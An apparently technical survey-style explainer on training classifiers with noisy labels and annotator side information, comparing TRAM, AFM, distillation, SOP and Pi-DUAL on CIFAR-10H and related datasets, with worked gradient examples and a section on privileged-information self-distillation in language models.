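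The random values average zero, so the average target is 0.7 · sin(2πx) + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7 · sin(2πx). At x = 0.25 the clean value is 1, but a model that has perfectly learned the average predicts 0.7. Over the whole range, its mean squared error against the clean sine is 0.3² × ½ = 0.045, and more data would not reduce it.

Collier and colleagues trained two networks on 2,500 examples, one with a and one without. They then froze the features each network had learned and fitted a linear model on top. The linear model using features learned with a fitted 0.7 · sin(2πx) almost perfectly, and the other fitted it clearly worse, but neither recovered the clean sine.

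In this example, one could recover it by training a network on x and a and then always setting a = 0, the value for a reliable target. But real side information rarely includes a value known to indicate a reliable target. Wang and colleagues argue that methods such as TRAM can perform worse than methods without side information mainly because they aim to predict the observed labels. Their own method, Pi-DUAL, is designed to learn the clean labels directly.

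Shrinkage does less damage in classification, where the answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose 30% of labels are random picks among ten classes. The average then gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73 and every other class 0.03. The correct class stays on top as long as some labels are not random. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the same effect in AFM, where side information drawn from mislabelled examples adds a low, roughly constant "noise floor" to the wrong classes, which seldom changes the top class. The probability is still wrong, which matters to anyone who uses the model's confidence, because the model assigns 73% to an answer that is certain.

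Mistakes are more harmful when they all go the same way. If 60% of the annotators who see a certain photograph of a hare call it a rabbit, the average gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.6, so even a perfect marginal gets that photograph wrong.

### The objection that the architecture does the work

An ordinary network trained on the observed labels also learns to estimate p(ỹ | x), so side information can help only by making this average easier to learn, for example with less training or fewer examples. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no solid evidence of such a benefit in realistic settings.

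Provodin and colleagues repeated the sine experiment with an extra control, a TRAM network that received zeros in place of a throughout training. Collier and colleagues had used zeros only at test time, after training with the real values. TRAM with zeros performed identically to TRAM with the real a. It had no information about which targets were random, so its advantage over the ordinary network could not have come from that information. Provodin and colleagues attribute the advantage to the architecture. Their TRAM network had an extra hidden layer in the head with side information, which the ordinary network lacked.

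Longer training then removed TRAM's lead. After 200 epochs, the ordinary network matched TRAM on training sets of various sizes, and both had settled on the shrunken average. Provodin and colleagues object to the phrase "explain away" because neither network had removed the effect of the random targets. In versions with yes-or-no labels and four kinds of corruption, TRAM again learned faster, but the ordinary network eventually matched it.

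The gains from distillation were also fragile. In the simulation where a was the distance from the class boundary, the student led by 95% to 87% with 200 training examples, but the lead disappeared with 2,000. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also reported gains on handwritten digits, where the student received low-resolution images and the teacher received the full ones. Those gains appeared around 50 epochs and disappeared with more training. In an experiment with a robot arm, Provodin and colleagues traced the gain to the code, which divided the teacher's soft labels by the temperature and so pushed the student's targets towards zero. The student did best when every target was exactly zero.

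They also tested the methods on four real datasets. The scores for the first two datasets measure how well the model ranks cases, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect ranking. The scores for the other two are accuracies in per cent. The teacher also has the side information at test time.

| Dataset | Side information | None | TRAM | Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers (will a shopper buy?) | Clicks, additions to the cart | 63.13 | 62.89 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
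| Heart Disease | Social and demographic data, such as age and income | 61.64 | 61.62 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| NASA-NEO (is an asteroid hazardous?) | Some of the asteroid's properties | 90.28 | 90.26 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoker or Drinker | Some of the patient's data | 69.05 | 66.54 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

Neither method gave a meaningful gain on any dataset, and TRAM lost 2.5 points on the last one. The teachers' scores show that the side information was useful to a model that kept access to it.

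*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates the potential of side information from its realisation. The potential is the advantage of a model that always has the information over one that never does. The realisation is the part of that advantage that remains when the information is no longer available. On Repeat Buyers, the potential was about 10 points and the realisation was zero.

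### Does the objection apply to annotator signals?

The four real datasets are weak evidence about annotator signals, because none of them records who supplied a label or how. A click helps predict a purchase, but not whether the purchase was recorded wrongly. Such side information can even do harm, because if a predicts the correct labels well, TRAM's extractor may learn less from x. This may have happened on Smoker or Drinker. The results are a good reason not to expect gains from arbitrary extra columns, although privileged information is often presented as if they would help.

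The sine experiment is harder to dismiss, since its side information marks exactly which targets are random, and zeros still did as well. It does undermine the use that Collier and colleagues made of the experiment. But it lacks the problem that TRAM is meant to solve. With 2,500 points spread along a single line, a small network has many neighbours for each point, and the random targets average out before it can memorise them. Collier and colleagues had noted that TRAM helps most when a network is large enough to overfit to wrong labels. On ImageNet, its gain fell from 0.8 to 0.3 points when they cut the network to a quarter of its size. (Provodin and colleagues suggest instead that the full-size network had not trained for long enough.)

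On CIFAR-10H, longer training had the opposite effect to that in the sine experiment. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained to the last epoch instead of stopping early, TRAM fell to 59.2%, but its lead over the ordinary network grew from 9.9 to 16.6 points, which unfinished training of the ordinary network cannot explain.

The content of the side information also affected TRAM's accuracy, which suggests that the architecture alone doesn't explain the results. With the same type of network on the same photographs, accuracy ranged from 38.3% when a was the observed label itself to 67.8% when a was an artificial signal built from the clean labels. On relabelled ImageNet, Collier and colleagues removed the labeller's confidence and kept only its ID, and TRAM's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, compared with 71.7% without side information.

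Bokov and colleagues found a similar dependence in a small simulation with 50 training points. Labels near the boundary between two classes were unreliable, and the side information was a measurement of each point's distance from the boundary. As they added noise to the measurement, the gain in accuracy on clean labels shrank to zero. However, they specified in advance how distance relates to reliability, whereas TRAM has to learn which annotators are reliable.

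Nobody appears to have tested TRAM on CIFAR-10H when a contains no information. Provodin and colleagues ran the zeros control only on synthetic data, and neither Collier and colleagues nor Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report one. If TRAM with zeros reached about 65% on the "worst" labels, its lead there would come from the architecture, and if it stayed near 55%, the lead would come from the annotators' records. Shuffling the records among the photographs would be a less clean control, because a network can use any values that differ between examples to memorise wrong labels. The closest existing result is for Pi-DUAL, which reached 71.3% with the real records and 53.5% with only random identifiers, against 51.1% for an ordinary network.

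## How to tell whether a signal will help or harm

TRAM gained accuracy from side information on CIFAR-10H and lost accuracy on the Smoker or Drinker data, so the outcome depends on what a contains. To isolate that effect, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept the photographs, the observed labels and the training methods fixed in 2023 and changed only a. They compared four signals:

- the annotators' original records, such as ID, experience and time taken;
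- a noise indicator, which is 1 if the observed label is wrong and 0 if it is correct;
- the observed label itself;
- a "near-optimal" signal, made of the noise indicator plus the observed label if that label is wrong, or plus zeros if it is correct.

A real project can't use the noise indicator or the near-optimal signal, because building either one requires clean labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on the "worst" version of CIFAR-10H, where 64.6% of the observed labels are wrong. An ordinary network without side information reached 55.0%.

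| Side information | TRAM | AFM |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' records | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Noise indicator | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Observed label | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Near-optimal signal | 67.8 | 74.4 |

Distillation hardly responded to the choice of signal. Its accuracy stayed between 44.5% and 49.9% with all four, below that of the ordinary network.

### Why the observed label does so much harm

When a is the observed label, the TRAM head that receives it only has to copy it. In the training curves, this head soon fits every example, whether the label is right or wrong. But only this head's loss updates the feature extractor. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the raw output for each class is the predicted probability minus the target. Once the head gives the observed label a probability of 0.999, no class has a gradient larger than 0.001 in magnitude, so the extractor almost stops changing, which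 researchers call gradient starvation. The head without side information then has to classify photographs from features that barely distinguish a dog from a ship.

AFM fails in a related way because its network also learns to copy a. Averaging over sampled labels then gives the frequency of each class in the training set, whatever the photograph shows. After training to the last epoch, AFM scored 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. Early stopping raised this to 29.5%, probably by keeping a model that did not yet rely entirely on a.

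Using the observed label as side information does as much damage when the label is correct as when it is wrong. On the "uniform" version of CIFAR-10H, where only 4.9% of the labels are wrong, the ordinary network reached 85.8% accuracy, while TRAM with this side information reached 47.3%.

Few people would deliberately include the observed label in a signal, but other fields can reveal it indirectly. A list of stated confidences such as "hare 70, rabbit 30" usually does, and so does the label the interface suggested, if annotators accept most suggestions. It is probably safer to give the network the highest confidence without the class name, and a yes-or-no field for whether the annotator accepted the suggestion. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues warn against adding metadata indiscriminately.

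### Why a perfect noise indicator is not enough

Suppose one photograph of a ship has the observed label "dog" and another has "truck". The noise indicator is 1 for both, which rules out "ship" but leaves nine other classes. The network therefore has to recognise each photograph to fit its label, and the extractor ends up memorising both photographs. The near-optimal signal supplies "dog" and "truck", so the head can fit both labels without the photographs. For correct labels it supplies only zeros, so the head has to learn from the image.

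A shortcut therefore helps when it covers only the wrong labels, and does harm when it also covers correct ones. The training curves support this. With the near-optimal signal, the head with side information fitted the wrong labels fastest and the other head fitted them slowest. Accuracy on the correctly labelled examples was also higher than with the other signals.

The annotators' records also worked partly as a shortcut. When the head with side information received these records instead of the noise indicator, it fitted the wrong labels faster, and the other head fitted fewer of them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the indicator's two values are too few to tell the wrongly labelled examples apart from one another. An annotator's ID combined with a response time is different for almost every label, so a network can learn to predict the wrong label from the record instead of the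 photograph.

With early stopping, the evidence that real records can beat a perfect indicator is weak. TRAM scored 1.6 points higher with the records, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.1 over five runs, but AFM did better with the indicator. The records' advantage is much clearer after training to the last epoch, when the network has had time to memorise. TRAM then scored 59.2% with the records and 46.5% with the indicator. AFM scored 61.2% with the records and 39.3% with the indicator, below the ordinary network's 42.6%. The near-optimal signal still gave 77.4% for TRAM and 79.3% for AFM.

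A rough calculation shows why AFM can do so well with the near-optimal signal, even though most of the values it samples correspond to a wrong label. About 35% of the samples come from correctly labelled examples, and with these the network predicts from the photograph. Each of the other 65% corresponds to a class, which the network then predicts. If those classes occur equally often, these samples give each class a probability of about 0.065. A photograph of a ship then gets a probability of about 0.42 for "ship" and 0.065 for each other class.

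### The size of each part of the network

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also separately varied the size of the feature extractor and the size of the part that processes the side information, a. As the extractor grew, test accuracy on CIFAR-10H first rose and then fell, while training accuracy on the wrong labels went up. A large extractor can memorise photographs easily, so the network needs the shortcut through a less. Enlarging the part that processes a had the opposite effect. The larger part fitted more of the wrong labels using a, and the head that doesn't receive a fitted fewer.

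A very large extractor can do harm, yet TRAM gave a smaller gain on ImageNet with a quarter-size network. These results could both be explained if side information can help only when a network is large enough to overfit, but not so large that it memorises everything from the image.

For TRAM, a larger side-information head is the less compute-intensive change to try, because the head isn't needed after training. But it is unlikely to make a poor signal useful. On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, where the side information consists of averages, a larger head brought no clear benefit.

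### Random identifiers and TRAM++

If a model uses a mislabelled photograph only to identify the example, another unique value could work just as well. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by adding a random vector to each example's side information. On the CIFAR datasets, the vector had 8, 14 or 28 numbers. The resulting method, TRAM++, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10H from 64.9% to 66.8%. The same addition raised AFM's accuracy from 64.0% to 68.2%.

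Correctly labelled examples get a random vector too, but the network does not use the vectors to memorise every label. This is probably because it fits most of the correct labels early, before it has memorised thousands of unrelated vectors. For the wrong labels that remain, the vector is easier to use than the photograph.

This protection depends on the network learning patterns before it memorises individual labels. On the arithmetic tasks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, networks fitted the whole training set long before their test accuracy improved much. In such a case, the network might use a random identifier to memorise the correct labels too.

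Something like this may have happened on CIFAR-10H when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave TRAM a heteroscedastic output layer, which models how uncertain each label is. That version scored 67.7% without random identifiers and 56.5% with them. They suspect the network used the identifiers to memorise correct labels, but do not know why this happened only with this layer.

The identifiers may not account for all of TRAM++'s gain of 1.9 points, because the researchers also tuned the weight of one head's loss and the size of the other head, which they had not done for basic TRAM. Identifiers also cannot replace the annotators' records, since Pi-DUAL did far worse with identifiers alone.

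### Combining TRAM with SOP

Even good records do not account for every mistake. Sparse over-parameterisation (SOP) needs no side information and instead gives each training example its own adjustable error term. It trains the network so that

f(xᵢ) + uᵢ ⊙ uᵢ − vᵢ ⊙ vᵢ

matches the observed label ỹᵢ. Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, uᵢ and vᵢ each hold one number per class, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. For a ship labelled "dog", the error term can raise "dog" and lower "ship", which leaves f free to predict "ship". Only f remains after training.

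Squaring keeps most error terms small because the gradient for each number in uᵢ or vᵢ is proportional to the number itself. A value that starts near zero therefore grows only if many updates push it the same way. Keeping them small suits a dataset with few wrong labels. On the "worst" labels, most of which are wrong, SOP alone reached 59.2%.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues combined the two methods. They first trained with TRAM, using random identifiers and a larger side-information head. Then they used SOP to fine-tune the extractor and the head that doesn't use side information, removing the stop-gradient so that the loss could update both. The combination reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for TRAM++. It trained for 120 epochs and TRAM++ for 90, so longer training may explain part of the difference. But SOP alone also trained for 120 epochs, and the combination beat it by 11.7 points.

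SOP is hard to use on very large datasets. With 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, its error terms would need about 2.6 billion extra numbers, and the researchers did not run it on ImageNet-PI.

### Checks that need no clean labels

A team without clean labels can't repeat the four-signal experiment, but it can look for the same effects. The checks below are inferences from that experiment, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did not test them as a procedure.

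**Can the signal alone predict the observed label?** One way to check is to train a small classifier on *a* alone and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. A high score is a warning that the signal may keep the extractor from learning enough from the photographs. However, the near-optimal signal would also score highly, at about 68% on the "worst" labels. It reveals the observed label for the 64.6% of examples that are mislabelled, and guessing among ten classes gets about a tenth of the rest. A low score does not show that a signal is useful either, because a random number would score just as low.

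It therefore matters which labels the signal predicts. We can compare those labels with the predictions of an ordinary network on photographs it did not train on. If they mostly agree, the shortcut probably covers correct labels, and the field responsible should be removed from a. If they mostly disagree, the signal may be helpful. This comparison can't distinguish wrong labels from correct labels on difficult photographs.

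One check is to plot how often each head predicts the observed label during TRAM training. If the head with side information reaches nearly 100% within a few epochs while the other improves slowly, the extractor is probably receiving too little gradient to learn well. A more moderate lead could come from wrong labels or correct ones, and the plot can't show which.

Training the same network three times shows the effect of zeroing or shuffling the signal. One run uses zeros in place of the signal, one uses the records shuffled among the examples, and one uses the real records. The zeros must be there throughout training, as in the control that Provodin and colleagues ran on synthetic data. All three runs need the same amount of tuning.

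| Comparison | What a gain suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros against an ordinary network | The architecture helps by itself | Whether the records are useful |
| Shuffled records against zeros | The network uses the records as identifiers | Whether their content matters |
| Real records against shuffled ones | The link between a record and its label matters | Which field is responsible |

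If the real records do worse than the shuffled ones, they may be revealing correct labels. Shuffling a single field tests that field alone. For example, shuffling response times among labels from the same annotator shows whether the times add information beyond the annotator's ID.

Without clean labels, these runs still have to be scored by accuracy on held-out observed labels, which can understate large differences. Suppose 64.6% of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes. A correct prediction then matches the observed label 35.4% of the time and an incorrect one 7.2% of the time, so a 10-point gain in true accuracy raises the score by only 2.8 points. The validation set for CIFAR-10H had 400 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single score. With a noise rate of 9%, the same 10-point gain would raise the score by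 9 points.

This may explain why clean validation labels helped the methods with side information more than the ordinary network. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used them to choose the settings and the stopping point, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 70.6% for AFM with the original records, and from 67.8% to 77.4% for TRAM with the near-optimal signal. When many annotators make the same mistake, a model that repeats it can even score higher on the observed labels than one that doesn't. A few hundred labels checked by experts would make these comparisons more reliable.

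### The same controls on language models

In 2026, researchers ran similar controls on self-distillation, in which a language model acts as its own teacher. The student answers a problem, and the teacher, which is given extra text, supplies target probabilities for each next word. The controls tested whether the content of that extra text matters.

Replacing a problem's solution with the solution to a different problem is a form of shuffling. Shrestha and Tessier tried this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). The model's average score on four mathematics tests was 35.6% before training, 59.5% after training with the correct solutions, and 67.6% after training with the mismatched ones. They trained each version only once. Mismatched solutions had no such advantage when the training problems came from science.

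The loss function may be part of the reason. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common version, which caps each word's contribution at a tiny value, moves the student away from the teacher. Shrestha and Tessier used the same cap in this comparison. Without the cap, students moved towards the teacher, wrote shorter answers and became less accurate. When He and colleagues deliberately trained students away from the teacher, accuracy rose sharply whether the solutions were relevant or irrelevant.

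A signal can also help the teacher a great deal without helping the student. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model hard problems that it had failed 12 times. It succeeded on 1% of new attempts without the solution and 64% with it. Yet students of that size scored 15 points higher on competition problems when their teacher had seen only the problem.

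The teacher's extra information can bias how a student reasons. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model with a larger teacher. The student's average score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. The teacher that saw the solution discouraged words such as "wait", which often begin a correction, and students trained this way used fewer of them. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), some students referred to "the given solution" at test time, although they had seen only the question.

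Privileged information does help in some studies. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, gave a teacher the recorded actions of a stronger model and had the teacher and student share parameters. On a travel-planning benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 44.1% with the best version of their method and 27.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

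Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, looked for measurements that could predict such gains before training. They compared 16 kinds of privileged information on three benchmarks with three student models. The amount the information improved the teacher did not reliably predict the student's later performance. On one benchmark, where the teacher could copy the last action of a recorded solution, the two were negatively correlated for two of the three models.

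A better guide was how much more the information lowered the probability of the student's words at mistaken steps than at comparable ones. This measure correlated positively with performance in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. As with the near-optimal signal, it concerns whether a signal acts specifically on mistakes. But it requires a judge to mark the mistaken steps, and people working with noisy labels do not yet know where the mistakes are.

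## Training separate networks for correct and wrong labels

A model can use the annotators' records to estimate which labels are wrong while it trains, even though nobody can mark them in advance. Pi-DUAL (Wang et al., 2024) does this with three networks. One predicts the clean label from the photograph, another predicts mistakes from the annotators' records, and the third, a gate, sets how much each contributes.

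### The labelling process behind the design

Wang and colleagues start from an assumption about where observed labels come from:

ỹ = (1 − γ(a)) · y(x) + γ(a) · ε(a)

Here y(x) is the clean label of photograph x, γ(a) is either 0 or 1, and ε(a) is the class that the annotator gives by mistake. The annotator gives the clean label when γ(a) is 0, and gives ε(a) when γ(a) is 1, whatever the photograph shows.

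This would be exactly right if *a* recorded everything about the moment of labelling, for instance that the careless annotator clicked "dog" without looking at the ship. Real records contain much less: an annotator's ID can reveal that they are careless, but not which class they picked for a particular photograph. Pi-DUAL therefore adds random identifiers, as TRAM++ does, to account for these unpredictable mistakes.

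The model copies the assumed process, with networks in place of the unknown functions:

h(x, a) = (1 − g(a)) · f(x) + g(a) · e(a)

The prediction network f takes only the photograph as input, while the noise network e and the gate g take only the side information. Both f and e output one logit per class, which is a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The gate g outputs a number between 0 and 1.

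Pi-DUAL's only loss is the cross-entropy between the softmax of h and the observed label. TRAM has a separate loss for its head without side information, but Pi-DUAL has no such loss for f. This means f can predict "ship" for a photograph labelled "dog" without increasing the loss, as long as e and g make h predict "dog".

### The training procedure

For CIFAR-10H, the steps are as follows:

1. Give each training example its own random vector and append it to the side information a.
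2. Pass the photograph through f, a Wide ResNet (a standard image network) with 28 layers, to get ten logits.
3. Pass a through a layer of 1,024 units that e and g share. Two more layers give the ten logits of e, and two separate ones give the gate's single output.
4. Combine the logits, apply the softmax and compute the cross-entropy with the observed label.
5. Update all three networks together. Repeat for 90 epochs, in batches of 256 examples.
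6. Discard e and g, and classify new photographs with f alone.

A prediction therefore takes the same compute as with an ordinary network. Training takes slightly longer, by about 11% per step on ImageNet.

Pi-DUAL has only one extra setting to tune, the length of the random vector, and Wang and colleagues tried 4, 8, 12 and 16 numbers. They also tried two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), for a total of 16 combinations. They searched 96 combinations for TRAM++ and 48 for SOP, so Pi-DUAL's higher accuracy doesn't come from more tuning. On the CIFAR datasets, they applied no weight decay to the noise network and the gate, which makes it easier for both to memorise.

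### A worked example

Take three classes, ship, dog and truck, and a photograph of a ship with the observed label "dog". Late in training, suppose f outputs (4, 0, 0), which favours "ship", e outputs (0, 6, 0), which favours "dog", and the gate is at 0.9. The combined logits are

0.1 × (4, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 6, 0) = (0.4, 5.4, 0).

The softmax gives "dog" a probability of 221.4 / 223.9 = 0.989, so the model fits the wrong label almost perfectly while f still predicts "ship".

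The gradient at the combined "dog" logit (predicted probability minus target) is 0.989 − 1 = −0.011. The dog logit of f has a weight of 0.1 in the sum, so its gradient is −0.0011. In ordinary training, f would have to fit the label by itself. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.018, so the gradient would be −0.982, almost 900 times larger. Most of the reduction comes from the noise network, which has already fitted the label and so makes the gradient 88 times smaller. The gate makes it another ten times smaller.

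The gate has to reach 0.9 without any signal that marks the label as wrong. Suppose that early in training the gate is at 0.5 for every example, e outputs only zeros, and f has already learned to recognise ships. The combined logits are then (2, 0, 0), and "ship" has a probability of 0.79. The gradient with respect to the gate is the sum over classes k of (probability − target) × (eₖ − fₖ). For the label "dog" this is 0.79 × (−4) = −3.1, so gradient descent raises the gate. For the label "ship" it is (0.79 − 1) × (−4) = +0.85, so the gate falls.

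The gate learns from differences between f's predictions and the observed labels, which works only if f learns the common patterns before it memorises individual mistakes. The annotators' records let the gate generalise. If f's predictions differ from many of one annotator's labels, the gate's value also rises for that annotator's other labels, including some on examples that f has not yet learned to classify.

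The gate's output is not the probability that a label is wrong. Halving 1 − g and doubling the logits of f leaves the combined logits unchanged, so training doesn't determine the scale of either. The uncertain scale also affects how far f's confidence can be trusted. If the gate stayed at 0.5 for correct labels, the model would have fitted "ship" with a probability of 0.79 during training, but f alone would give it 0.96 at test time, although the predicted class would be the same.

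### Accuracy on CIFAR-10H

Wang and colleagues tested Pi-DUAL on the "worst" version of CIFAR-10H. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. ELR (early-learning regularisation), which uses no side information, keeps a network's predictions close to those it made early in training.

| Method | Side information | With early stopping | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 51.1 | 42.4 |
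| ELR | No | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| SOP | No | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| AFM | Yes | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| TRAM++ | Yes | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Pi-DUAL | Yes | 71.3 | 73.8 |

Pi-DUAL outperformed TRAM++ by 4.5 points with early stopping and by 9.1 points without it. The training curves were consistent with the two networks' intended roles. The prediction network's accuracy on wrongly labelled examples stayed very low, and the noise network fitted mostly those examples.

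Early stopping seems to have hurt Pi-DUAL. The standard deviation over the five runs was 3.3 points with early stopping and 0.3 without. The validation set is small and most of its labels are wrong, so the epoch with the best validation score can easily be a poor one. Unlike an ordinary network, Pi-DUAL does not get worse late in training, so the last epoch is probably the better choice on data this noisy.

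The result is still about 15 points below the 88.4% that the same network reaches with clean labels. Some of that gap would remain even with a perfect gate, because the training data contain only about 3,400 correct labels once the validation set is removed. The network trained on clean labels had nearly three times as many.

These results come from data that the "worst" selection made unusually noisy. Wang and colleagues report no results for the "uniform" version, where TRAM and AFM gave no meaningful gain. On the two datasets whose side information consists of averages, Pi-DUAL did only about as well as the best methods without side information.

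### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues also removed or changed one part of Pi-DUAL at a time. All the accuracies below are for CIFAR-10H with early stopping.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Pi-DUAL | 71.3 |
| Mixing probabilities instead of logits | 62.2 |
| Adding TRAM's loss | 61.6 |
| No gate | 61.5 |
| No noise network | 59.7 |
| Noise network also sees the photograph | 57.8 |
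| Only random identifiers as side information | 53.5 |
| Ordinary network | 51.1 |

Without the noise network, the gate can still weaken a suspicious label's effect on f, but there is no other network to fit that label. In the worked example, the combined logits would be (0.4, 0, 0), and the gradient on f's dog logit would be only 14 times smaller than in ordinary training, instead of almost 900 times. The accuracy of 59.7% is still well above an ordinary network's, so lowering the weight of suspicious labels helps by itself.

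TRAM's loss trains f on every observed label, which exposes it to the mistakes again. Accuracy fell by about ten points with this loss, which is direct evidence for Pi-DUAL's main design choice. However, accuracy with this loss also varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 4.8 points).

A noise network that also receives the photograph as input can use it to memorise wrong labels. It can also learn the correct labels, which weakens the training signal for f, the network meant to learn them. Withholding the photograph from the noise network keeps the two networks' roles separate.

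The version that mixes probabilities scored nine points below full Pi-DUAL. This result is harder to explain, and Wang and colleagues give no reason for it. The version computes (1 − g) · softmax(f) + g · softmax(e), which is closer to the assumed process, in which each label comes from one source or the other. In the worked example, it would still make the gradient on f about 500 times smaller than in ordinary training.

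Network size mattered less. Noise and gating networks with 512 to 4,096 units per layer gave between 71.2% and 72.8%. Using two layers instead of three gave 68.9%, and using four gave 70.1%, both within the spread between runs. With a different image network, ResNet-34, Pi-DUAL reached 69.3% and ordinary training reached 51.4%.

### Which parts of the records matter

The critique of TRAM by Provodin and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, does not cover Pi-DUAL. Controls by Wang and colleagues suggest that Pi-DUAL's gains come mostly from the side information rather than the architecture. Pi-DUAL gained 20.2 points over an ordinary network when it had the annotators' records, but only 2.4 points when its side information was just random identifiers.

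In another experiment, they replaced the records of some examples with random values, giving each a random annotator ID and random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| Share of records replaced | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3 |
| 25% | 66.4 |
| 50% | 63.9 |
| 75% | 52.6 |
| 100% | 47.2 |

With a quarter of the records corrupted, Pi-DUAL did about as well as TRAM++ did with intact records. With all of them corrupted, it fell about four points below the ordinary network, a gap about twice its standard error. It also did six points worse than when it was given only random identifiers, although neither version had real information about the annotators. The extra random numbers may have made it easier for the noise network to memorise correct labels as well. A team that isn't sure its logs match the right examples should therefore check them before using Pi-DUAL.

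Wang and colleagues then removed one field at a time. Accuracy fell to 55.9% without the annotator ID, but rose to 73.6% without the times and 74.4% without the trial index, which is the label's position in the annotator's sequence. Full Pi-DUAL probably scored lower than these two versions because early stopping picked some poor epochs, not because the fields are harmful. It reached 73.8% at the last epoch, close to both results, and both varied very little between runs. The experiment suggests that times and positions added little once the model had the ID.

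Pi-DUAL did not need random identifiers here either. The real records are already nearly unique to each label, and it reached 71.6% without the identifiers. The identifier's length, the only setting Pi-DUAL adds, therefore hardly matters on this dataset. The identifiers did help on the two datasets with averaged records.

The "worst" version keeps far more labels from careless annotators than from careful ones, which helps explain why the ID matters so much even though the average is only about four labels per person. Each person labelled about 200 photographs, and someone who picked classes at random would get about 180 wrong. The "worst" version keeps about a quarter of all wrong labels, so about 45 of these would remain. It keeps a correct label only when all of the roughly 51 people who labelled the photograph were right, and then it keeps just one of the 51. On average, fewer than one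 of this person's 20 correct labels would remain.

A careful annotator with four mistakes would end up with about one wrong label and one or two correct ones. Almost every label from a careless person in this dataset is therefore wrong, and the ID is almost a noise indicator for the people who contribute the most labels. An ordinary project, with one randomly assigned label per photograph, would keep all 20 of the careless person's correct labels, and its other annotators would have far more correct labels than wrong ones. The CIFAR-10H results, in which the ID added 15 points and response times seemed useless, are therefore a poor guide to how much either would help on other datasets.

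### Pi-DUAL+

Methods for noisy labels often improve a lot when they add techniques developed for learning with few labels. Pi-DUAL+ adds two of these, label smoothing and a consistency loss, and trains for 300 epochs instead of 90. Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the observed class to the others, which discourages overconfident predictions. The consistency loss penalises f for giving different predictions for a lightly and a heavily altered copy of the same photograph. This loss doesn't use the label, so f can also learn from photographs whose labels the gate has discounted.

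Pi-DUAL+ reached 83.2% on CIFAR-10H. Wang and colleagues compared it with methods that use similar techniques but no side information:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pi-DUAL+ | 83.2 |
| DivideMix | 71.7 |
| PES (semi) | 71.2 |
| SOP+ | 66.0 |
| CORES* | 57.8 |
| ELR+ | 54.5 |

DivideMix trains two networks, each of which picks out probably mislabelled examples for the other to treat as unlabelled. It matched basic Pi-DUAL without any annotator records, so reaching about 71% on this dataset does not require side information. However, its procedure is more complicated than basic Pi-DUAL's. Pi-DUAL+ is a fairer comparison because it also uses such techniques, and it(with side information) led DivideMix by 11.5 points.

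No experiment tests the two additions apart from the longer training, so it is unclear which of them produced the 12-point gain over basic Pi-DUAL. SOP gained about 15 points from the upgrade to SOP+.

### When mistakes depend on the photograph

The assumed process excludes mistakes that depend on what the photograph shows. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 photographs of animals correctly, except for the 50 hares, which they call rabbits. All 1,000 labels have the same annotator ID. If the gate stays low for this person, f trains on the 50 wrong labels, and if it rises, f loses the 950 correct ones. The gate can single out the 50 wrong labels only by memorising their random identifiers.

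Pi-DUAL cannot correct a mistake that most annotators make. If most of them label photographs of hares "rabbit", f learns this pattern as early as any correct one. Its predictions then agree with the wrong labels, so the gate treats the few "hare" labels as wrong instead.

CIFAR-10H violates the assumption, because its mistakes are concentrated in the harder photographs, but Pi-DUAL still gained 20 points on it. The assumption evidently does not have to hold exactly. However, the "worst" selection also favours careless annotators, whose mistakes depend little on the photograph. The dataset may therefore suit Pi-DUAL better than one in which careful people confuse similar classes.

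### When the gate discounts correct labels

The loss treats correct and wrong labels the same way. If the gate were at 1 for every example and the noise network had memorised every label from its identifier, the loss would be close to zero and f would have learned nothing. The mechanism that protects f from wrong labels in the worked example also reduces what f learns from correct labels just as much. Suppose f has not yet learned to recognise ships and outputs (0, 0, 0), while e outputs (6, 0, 0) for a correct "ship" label and the gate is at 0.9. The gradient on f's ship logit is over 700 times smaller than in ordinary training.

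In practice, f usually learns the correct labels before the noise network can memorise them, but nothing guarantees this order. The noise network could memorise them first where networks memorise before they generalise, or where the side information reveals the observed label, which the noise network could then copy as TRAM's head did. Wang and colleagues report no test of Pi-DUAL with such side information.

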